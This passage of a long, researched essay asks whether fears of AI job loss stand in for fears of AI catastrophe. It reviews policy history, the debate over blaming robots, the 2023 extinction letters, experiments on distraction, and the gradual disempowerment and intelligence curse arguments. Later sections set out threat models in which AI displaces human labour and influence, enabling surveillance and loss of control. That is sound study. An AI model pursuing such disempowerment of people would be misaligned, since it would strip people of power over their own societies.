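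The next administration was less interested in either. In March 2017 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told Axios that AI would not take American jobs for another 50 to 100 years and that he was not worried about it. Many researchers expected machines to match people at everything within that time.

Handel writes that the 47% figure and similar claims led to congressional hearings and government reports. But Congress was interested in more than jobs. Senator Ted Cruz, chairing a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" in November 2016, warned that China or Russia might overtake the United States. In December 2017 Senator Maria Cantwell and others introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which would have created a committee to advise on competitiveness, the workforce, bias and legal responsibility. The bill defined artificial general intelligence but did not ask the committee to study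 whether people could lose control of it. The AI JOBS Act of 2018 would have required the Department of Labor to report on AI and work. Neither bill passed.

In 2020 the House Budget Committee held a hearing on AI and the workforce, which the engineers' association ASME summarized in *House Budget Committee Hearing Discusses Artificial Intelligence*. The chairman, John Yarmuth, cited the OECD's 14% figure and the danger of wider income gaps. The economist Susan Athey wanted AI that assists employees instead of replacing them, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution proposed savings accounts for lifelong education. Another witness, Jason Matheny, had published *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* in 2007. According to ASME, he requested funding for safety research, AI testing and American chip factories. The summary does not mention extinction. Someone using jobs as a proxy for extinction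 might have testified this way, but so might any witness invited to discuss the workforce.

In the National AI Initiative Act, which became law on January 1, 2021, Congress ordered a study of AI's effect on the workforce and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to draw up a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. By then lawmakers had taken up jobs, bias, security and competition with China, but had hardly addressed the risk of losing control of AI.

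### Andrew Yang's campaign

Andrew Yang, a businessman, ran for the Democratic presidential nomination on concern about job losses from automation. He said that automation had destroyed four million manufacturing jobs, many of them in the Midwestern states that elected Donald Trump, and that truck drivers, cashiers and call center workers would be next. He proposed a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for every adult, partly funded by a new sales tax. He dropped out in February 2020 after poor results in the first two states.

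Some of Andrew Yang's supporters also worried about an AI catastrophe, including Elon Musk, who endorsed him, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who helped host a fundraiser. In 2023 Yang signed an open letter that called for a pause in training powerful AI and mentioned both job losses and loss of control. These links don't make his campaign a proxy for fears of catastrophe, since the monthly check he proposed would have been an odd response to a threat of extinction.

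At a debate in October 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed Yang's view that automation was the main reason for the lost jobs, and blamed bad trade policy instead. Yang's side could cite a 2015 study in which Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University attributed about 88% of recent manufacturing job losses to rising productivity. But the economist Susan Houseman showed in 2018 that most of the apparent growth in factory output came from the computer industry, where statisticians count a faster chip as more output. Output in the rest of manufacturing had barely grown, so the productivity figures were weak evidence that robots had replaced the workers.

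### The charge that robots were a scapegoat

Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by unions, had been making Warren's argument for years. In *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt pointed out that much of the growth in wage inequality was among people in the same occupation. Automation that eliminated some occupations and spared others could not easily explain that. In *The Zombie Robot Argument Lurches On* (2017), Mishel and Josh Bivens added that if machines were replacing people faster than before, growth in output per hour and in investment in equipment and software should have sped up, but both had slowed.

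The institute had other explanations for low pay. By its figures, American productivity rose by 73% between 1973 and 2015, while the hourly pay of a typical worker rose by 11%, a gap that opened long before modern AI. Union membership fell from 20% of employees in 1983 to under 11% in 2016. Robert Scott, also at the institute, estimated that the growing trade deficit with China cost 3.4 million jobs between 2001 and 2015. By comparison, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attributed between 360,000 and 670,000 lost jobs to industrial robots from 1990 to 2007, or at most about 40,000 a year. Mishel and Bivens concluded that talk of robots was a distraction from policies that had taken power away from workers.

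Handel's occupational data give them some support. Telemarketing jobs fell by half between 2008 and 2018, but mostly because of do-not-call lists and caller ID. Computer programmer jobs fell by 41%, which government economists linked largely to offshoring. In a set of slides, Handel describes extreme automation scenarios as the latest in a series of theories that blame inequality on technology, and notes that inequality also has institutional explanations.

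The historian Aaron Benanav made a broader case in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020). He agreed with Yang and others that there was too little work to go around, but blamed slow growth. His argument rests on a simple relation:

growth in employment ≈ growth in output − growth in productivity

If factory productivity rises by 3% a year, the same machines can accompany employment growth of about 2% when output rises by 5%, or a fall of about 2% when output rises by only 1%. Benanav argued that since the 1970s too many countries had been making the same goods for markets that were growing too slowly. Most people who lost factory work ended up in insecure, badly paid service jobs rather than staying unemployed. He thought that fears of automation keep returning because of "a deep anxiety about the functioning of the labour market."

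### Replies and a test

Acemoglu and Restrepo answer the argument from slow productivity growth by pointing out that some automation is only "so-so." A self-checkout machine can replace a cashier without being much more productive, so the job disappears but productivity hardly rises. In later work, they attributed between 50% and 70% of the change in the American wage structure from 1980 to 2016 to the falling relative wages of groups whose routine work was automated. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) reports that numerous other studies have found slower wage growth in jobs more exposed to automation. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that automation played no part in inequality, but they are compatible with trade and weak unions having mattered too. A strong union, for example, might have won cashiers a share of the savings.

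The scapegoat argument is also mostly about the past. Slow productivity growth in the 2010s shows that robots were not transforming the economy then, but not what more capable machines would do later.

Blaming the wrong cause is different from using one concern as a proxy for another. A machinist who blames robots for a job that went to China is mistaken about the cause, but she really is worried about her livelihood. Mishel and Bivens mainly accused commentators of making that mistake and of drawing attention away from better remedies, which is a claim about competition for attention. Benanav came closer to a proxy claim, because he thought a general anxiety about work explained why people kept turning to stories about machines.

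If Benanav is right, fear of automation should fade when jobs are plentiful. Handel recounts that worries about computers prompted hearings and a presidential commission in the 1960s, but faded late in the decade as growth picked up and unemployment fell to 3.5%. Frey and Osborne wrote at a time of high unemployment, which they said had intensified the debate. But in late 2019 unemployment was back at 3.5% and Yang was still drawing crowds. Benanav could reply that the unemployment rate misses people stuck in bad jobs. That may be true, but it makes his explanation harder to test.

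Survey evidence from Latin America is also inconclusive. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed answers from more than 48,000 people in 16 countries. Fear of losing work to robots was highest in 2018 and lower in 2020. Education and political orientation predicted this fear more consistently than people's view of the economy, which counts somewhat against Benanav's argument. But the 2018 survey asked whether robots would take the respondent's job or a relative's, while the 2020 survey asked only about the respondent's own, so the change in wording may explain part of the decline.

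## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from work and pay

In the 2010s, economists at the Economic Policy Institute complained that talk of robots drew attention away from policies that had weakened workers. In 2023, critics of the AI industry made a similar complaint about talk of extinction. Their claim, the distraction hypothesis, is that warnings of an AI catastrophe reduce concern about harms AI already causes, or action on them.

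### The letters of 2023

Researchers had argued about this for several years, but the argument became prominent after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023. Its more than 31,000 signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, and whether they should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones," develop minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilization. They also called for well-funded institutions to cope with economic disruption, and cited a paper on how language models might affect the labor market.

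The letter's text combined the two concerns, though its main demand was less balanced. A pause on models stronger than GPT-4 might have delayed future job losses, but it would not have helped a copywriter whose clients had already switched to GPT-4.

In *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?*, the economist Avi Goldfarb (2024) turned the letter's economic worries into open questions for economists, which people can find important without having a view on superintelligence. They include whether AI will greatly raise productivity, what that would do to inequality, and when to start worrying about market power.

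Other researchers thought the letter had its priorities wrong. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, and three of that paper's authors objected. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and served the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors include the Musk Foundation. She called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have." Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender criticized the letter on Twitter, and Gebru and several colleagues also issued a statement through the Distributed AI Research Institute. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) describe the statement as a call to focus on concrete short-term risks, among which they include lost jobs,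 disinformation and bias.

The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on May 30 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and did not mention work. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks said that people also had to deal with immediate risks such as misinformation, but the statement itself was a much purer example of what critics disliked than the March letter had been.

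*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial published in Nature in June, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for AI, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating technology companies. The editorial also argued that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Alex Hanna and Bender wrote in Scientific American that "AI doomers" were using junk science to focus the world on a fantasy.

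Critics rarely explained how one subject would push out another. In an exception, a Noema essay, the AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so loud warnings of extinction could pull regulators, researchers and the public away from surveillance, disinformation and an economic system that is unprepared for AI. But limited attention does not determine which subject loses out. Warnings of extinction might displace news unrelated to AI, or prompt people who had never thought about AI to ask what else it could do to them.

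### The Bletchley dispute

That autumn the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data organized the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 5.5 million British workers. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that the signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, the International Trade Union Confederation and Amnesty International.

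Critics of the summit, including unions, called it a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks, and objected that the companies building AI systems were helping to shape the rules. They wanted attention to harms that people already suffer, such as "being fired from your job by algorithm," unfair loan decisions and police surveillance. They also said that a handful of technology companies were squeezing out artists and small businesses. These are economic complaints, but none is about mass unemployment. The unions emphasized software already in use that helps employers hire, manage and dismiss people.

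The summit's agenda gives the complaint some support. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and equality. The government had said that it did not mean to play down other problems, including "the potential for mass automation," and that existing international processes and national policy were better places to address them. This is a reasonable defense of a two-day international meeting, since a rogue AI could cross borders while employment law is mostly national, but it depends on governments addressing those other problems elsewhere.

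The signatories complained about distraction and also about being left out by the organizers. That exclusion could have happened just as easily at a summit on jobs. They did not dismiss future dangers, and argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones.

The Bletchley summit is the clearest example from 2023 of competition for attention, because a summit has a fixed number of sessions. But what the unions lost is unclear, because without the alarm about extinction, Sunak might have held no AI summit at all, rather than one about working conditions.

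### Where a distraction could happen

Talk of extinction could draw attention away from work and pay in at least five ways. A person who reads about extinction may worry less about her job. An editor may drop a story about layoffs to make room for one about rogue AI. A foundation may pay for research on controlling superintelligence instead of research on wages, and a legislature may spend its time on a bill about extinction risk instead of one about labor. A company may face less pressure over the harm it does now because its critics are focused on the harm it might do later.

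Talk of extinction could affect public concern, news coverage and government priorities separately. Voters could remain just as worried about their jobs while ministers spend their time on rogue AI, or newspapers could print little except extinction stories without changing what their readers fear. An experiment on readers therefore cannot rule out that such talk has drawn a foundation's or a government's attention away from work and pay.

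### Three experiments on individual worry

The best evidence on the first possibility comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each sample was balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

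One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

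Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants to rate existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they measured "capability", meaning how likely participants thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately about likelihood, meaning whether an outcome would occur within ten years, and impact, meaning how significant it would be if it did. The third experiment included all three measures.

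Before collecting the data, Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore also reported p-values adjusted for the number of tests. The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
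|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
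| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the distraction hypothesis held for individual worry, the headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate risks. In most comparisons those ratings rose slightly or barely changed, and in the first experiment they clearly rose.

The exception is the second experiment, in which the perceived impact of immediate risks fell by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but that is a poor reason to ignore the result, especially as the unadjusted value was below 0.01. A better reason to doubt it is that the third experiment found an estimated rise of 0.11 points. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42.

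The third experiment did not repeat the second exactly, though. Half the participants in the second were British, while all those in the third were American. Participants in the second also rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, rather than all of them as in the third. A small distraction effect among British readers remains possible. The paper's title is worded slightly more strongly than its main text, where Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

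Participants in the third experiment thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of both about equally. This is odd if they took extinction literally, since it would be far worse than any amount of misinformation. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room at the top, or people rate a risk's impact lower when they do not really believe in it.

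### What the experiments leave out

Hoes and Gilardi grouped job loss with bias and misinformation as an immediate risk and reported effects only for the whole group. An average could hide a change in concern about jobs. For example, if the group contained four harms, and concern about jobs fell by 0.3 points while concern about each of the other three rose by 0.1, the average would not change. The results are good evidence that extinction headlines do not reduce worry about present harms in general, but weaker evidence that they do not reduce worry about work and pay.

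The same grouping limits what their factor analysis can show. The technique finds sets of answers, called factors, that tend to rise and fall together, and it put existential and immediate risks in separate factors. That counts against the crudest proxy theory, in which fear of extinction is just general unease about present-day AI. But separate factors can still be correlated, and the analysis did not distinguish job loss from misinformation. A few people like Ana, the translator in the invented case, could also easily go unnoticed in a sample of thousands.

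The experiments also focused on beliefs rather than priorities. After reading about extinction, someone can still think job losses are just as likely but want the government to deal with the risk of extinction first. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks or sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact.

The experiments also did not recreate the competition for news space that worries critics. The control group read no headlines, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may take the place of one about layoffs. Readers might then know less about layoffs even if the extinction story did not distract them.

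The results helped change the debate. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, responded by saying publicly that he had been wrong, although he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He said he no longer believed in distraction, either in individual opinion or in the coalitions that influence policy. He thought that campaigners on extinction and on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though they were unwilling to work together. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more cautious. They accept that the experiments count against distraction among individuals, but treat its effect on public agendas, funding and regulation as unresolved.

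### Opinion pages and news

If talk of extinction had taken over the news, it should be easy to find there. Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which only 74 were really about it. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided the 74 among themselves and judged whether each article's core argument concerned a long-term risk, a short-term risk or no risk.

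Eleven articles were about long-term risk, 31 about short-term risk and 32 about neither. The number of articles rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, and articles on short-term risk increased more than those on long-term risk. Academics wrote most of the long-term articles, and one mathematician wrote four of them. No politicians, charities, campaign groups or academic computer scientists wrote any of these.

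Work was a minor subject throughout. The coders labeled only five of the 74 articles as about the labor market, compared with 16 on ethics and 10 on regulation, and some of the five were optimistic about jobs. Extinction did not receive much more space than work, and it seems unlikely that a handful of articles about it by a few academics displaced coverage of unions.

One exchange suggests that the two subjects can even draw attention to each other. On February 18, 2023, Göteborgs-Posten published an article accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Six days later it published one whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems." If the second article was a reply to the first, a warning about extinction gave its writers an opportunity to write about present harms. Moa Johansson co-wrote both the second article and the study. She disclosed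 this, and a different researcher classified the article.

The sample is small, each article had only one coder, and opinion pages differ from news. But other studies of news coverage suggest something similar. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an analysis of news from several world regions, existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, cognitive and content-safety risks and ahead of environmental ones. In Europe they ranked fourth. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage of most kinds of AI risk differs significantly between countries, which is a reason not to generalize from Sweden.

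Talk of extinction could still draw attention away from work and pay despite its small share of coverage, because front-page stories and interviews with famous scientists may matter more than their number suggests. But these counts fit poorly with the stronger claim that extinction dominates what people read about AI.

### Research money and pressure on companies

The case for distraction is stronger on funding. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, point to $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research. Most of this research is about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Loi and his co-authors also mention an Open Philanthropy-funded fellowship that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became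 one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

These facts show that people worried about catastrophe have money and access, but not that anyone else lost money. Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and if it had not funded alignment, it might have bought malaria nets rather than studies of wages. Evidence of distraction would have to include funders who moved money from work on present harms to work on future ones, or researchers who changed subject to get grants.

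Grants from 2023 suggest that funding for work on AI's present harms did not suddenly collapse. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. In 2021 it had given the group $570,000 over five years. It also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two years, slightly more than its previous grant, which had covered three years. In November ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so these figures could not reveal a slower change, and they do not show how much went to research on jobs. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers on the "Alignment" side dispute that there is a resource imbalance.

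One argument is that extinction is a convenient subject for companies. Loi and his co-authors reason that a company risks nothing by discussing it, because profits are safe if AI stays controllable and nobody will be left to collect them if it does not. By contrast, an essay in Undark lists lost jobs and growing inequality among the costs of AI that are expensive to mitigate, and notes that investors rewarded technology companies for laying off members of their ethics and privacy teams. A critic quoted by Bristow and colleagues complained that while everyone discussed an unknown machine destroying the world, "we're not talking about humans being underpaid."

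This explains why a company might prefer talking about extinction to talking about work and pay, but it doesn't show that the company has escaped any pressure. A company that tells legislators its product could kill everyone might get more regulation than it wanted.

### Taking the argument apart

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction argument from articles and interviews so that they could test each step. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

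1. It increases excitement about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies direct public discussion toward the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

A second premise is that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms if it has these effects. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract from present problems.

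On investment, they accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT is a better explanation because it attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. They also accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but note that tobacco and energy executives had the same influence while playing down risks. On the third effect, they cite OpenAI whistleblowers' allegation that the company used restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which a company eager to publicize those risks would be unlikely to do. On the fourth, they note that Biden's executive order covered job displacement, bias and fraud, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

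The paper concludes that claims of distraction are largely unsupported, but concedes that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing prejudice from training data may work well against bias but do little to prevent loss of control. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check how the examples were chosen.

The few laws and company statements given as examples are weak evidence. They show that some people pay attention to present harms, but few critics denied that. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that searches for AI ethics rose or held steady and that AI ethics organizations kept their funding. But ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything to do with AI. Attention to jobs could have grown in 2023, but by less than it would have without the extinction letters. Measuring the difference would require a comparison, such as counting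 later stories about work in similar newspapers that did and did not cover the May statement.

### When a diversion is a mistake

Even if it were proven that talk of extinction had drawn attention away from jobs, the shift could be justified if extinction is the more pressing problem. Calling it a distraction assumes that extinction matters less than jobs, which is what the two sides disagree about.

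In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares AI with commercial flying, which he says has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. He thinks Nature's editors skipped the question of whether the risk from AI is low enough to ignore, and dismissed the concerns of leading scientists as "fearmongering narratives" without the expertise to justify such confidence.

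Loi and his co-authors distrust this kind of reasoning. If one multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically unlimited number of future people, the result outweighs any present injustice, and workers' rights no longer affect the decision. They add that the probabilities are only experts' personal judgments, not frequencies from repeated trials. Price replies to a similar objection that people have to make decisions about new technologies without such frequencies. His principle also does not need trillions of future people, because the eight billion now alive are enough. But it shows only that the danger deserves to be taken seriously, not how to divide a summit's sessions or a research budget between extinction and work.

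Price argues that sensible regulation has to deal with both near and distant risks, and that specializing in one could be inefficient. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue that measures such as auditing AI systems would reduce both present harms and extreme risks.

Work on AI's present harms overlaps with work on extinction risk more for some harms than for others. An auditor who examines a hiring program for bias may develop methods that also help catch a dangerous model. But an audit would not restore a translator's lost income. Unemployment insurance, retraining and stronger bargaining rights require their own laws and budgets, so the two concerns are likely to compete more over these remedies than over bias or misinformation.

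## Arguments that losing work could itself lead to catastrophe

Some researchers think job loss and AI catastrophe could be stages of one process. They argue that if AI takes over most work, ordinary people will lose the power that makes governments and companies look after them, and that this loss could end in catastrophe even if no AI rebels. Anyone who believes this has a straightforward reason to voice both concerns, which a proxy claim treats as separate.

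This belief also makes it harder to tell from people's reactions to news about work whether they are using one concern as a proxy for another. Suppose a third translator, Clara, signs the same petition as Ana and Ben. When the agency cuts its rates, Clara, like Ana, worries more about the fate of humanity, because she sees the cut as an early step toward catastrophe. When the agency restores the rates, she keeps going to the meetings, since one firm's promise hardly affects how much the world will need human workers. Clara isn't using either concern as a proxy for the other, though she may be wrong about how one danger leads to the other.

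### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could lose influence over society step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in work, culture and government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, such as by voting, striking and boycotting. A more important reason, it argues, is that economies and governments have always needed human labor and thought. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labor, and consumer spending now makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work.

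Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to tasks that machines couldn't do. AI may eventually compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave them few such tasks. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for software. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to firms that didn't. Automation could also speed up because people expect it, since students and employers would stop investing in skills they thought machines would soon acquire.

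Governments depend on people too, for taxes, administration and defense. Kulveit and colleagues cite the scholar Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make governments more responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used AI to keep order would need neither its citizens' earnings nor their cooperation. A parallel argument concerns culture. Ideologies that ruin the communities that hold them have usually died out with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideologies without human believers.

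These changes could reinforce each other. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, win more favorable laws, and replace more workers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable or even rich, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. For example, if their share of all spending fell from 100% to 1% while the economy grew a thousandfold, they would be ten times as rich but have little economic influence. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself, and argue that it could plausibly lead to extinction.

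The thesis is hard to test in time. In one of the paper's illustrations, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything, so rising wages in the early years would not refute the thesis.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. They argue that governments and large companies invest in ordinary people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those institutions' hold on power. A government that needs productive taxpayers has reason to build schools, roads and honest courts. A technology company that needs programmers offers them high salaries and free meals.

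Some governments get much of their money from selling a natural resource instead of taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states. Resource-rich countries also tend to have slower growth and more poverty, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect labor-replacing AI to create the same incentives, because whoever controls it will receive large revenues without needing many workers. For instance, a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, even though parents may still prefer human teachers.

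They expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to staff its army and offices, and it has reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could also do the work of soldiers and officials, and it would not run out.

The comparison between AI and oil also appeals to people who are wary of talk about extinction. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns against letting hypothetical scenarios distract from realistic problems, but it also raises the concern that a few owners of AI could undermine human rights. It proposes making AI available to everyone. So the analogy can support the economic concern on its own, and linking it to catastrophe requires further argument.

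### Does the oil analogy hold?

Oil states have a mixed record of sharing their wealth with their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, public services expanded quickly and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, child deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers buy their people off with welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, and keep the money when they feel safe.

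Short summaries can easily omit this variation. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a "token tax" on AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as resource-rich states where most citizens "live in abject poverty." Oman's record on child mortality is hard to reconcile with that description.

Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the richest in the world. But Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable and mostly honest bureaucracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not.

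Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money, and say the curse will be taking hold when budgets look more like those of resource states. In 2022, corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. But by Drago and Laine's own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, with very different results for their people. The source of a government's money therefore cannot by itself determine how it treats people.

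In the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, Simon Lermen objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. He is right about those two countries. Masi and Ricciuti's results are better evidence because they concern what happened to countries after oil discoveries.

The evidence from oil states supports the modest claim that governments with easy revenue and weak accountability often neglect their people. It is somewhat reassuring for established democracies, which resemble Norway more than the Congo. But Norway's government still depends on Norwegian workers for much of its revenue and for nearly everything it does. No oil state has been able to do without its people entirely, so the situation that Drago and Laine fear has no direct historical precedent.

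Drago and Laine also cite the history of warfare as evidence that political power follows usefulness in the long run. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and both power and wealth became less concentrated. Drago and Laine concede that culture and institutions can resist this tendency for a long time.

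### Could votes, ownership or law replace the power of labor?

Politicians court pensioners, which shows that voters can have political influence without a job. This is only partly reassuring, because pensioners vote in countries whose governments still depend on everyone else's work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue but lose much of their effect. Politicians might rely on AI to draft and interpret laws that citizens could no longer understand, and a government that barely needed its citizens would lose less by restricting their rights.

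Ownership might protect people better than votes. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that if wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give it to people. But Davidson says that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to earn a significant income from it. Even large owners may not be safe. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

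A government could spread ownership through a public fund like Norway's, or tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on the government for their income just as the government stopped depending on them for its own. If the government later cut the payments, citizens could not threaten to withhold their labor or taxes. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on the government's goodwill, but less serious where courts and elections can still force it to pay.

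Laws could also require human oversight of important decisions or bar AI systems from owning property. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be stopgaps, since companies would profit from evading them and countries that adopted them might fall behind their rivals. Davidson is more hopeful about cooperation because only a few countries and companies lead in AI.

People may also resist losing their work. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for treating the public as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when English farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals who may be better placed to organize, and Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge,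 and he thinks the European Union may be better able to cushion job losses than the United States.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance could let a government stop unrest before it spreads. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the years before AI can replace most people, when workers could still use their bargaining power to win stronger voting rights, a share of ownership or legal protection.

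### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

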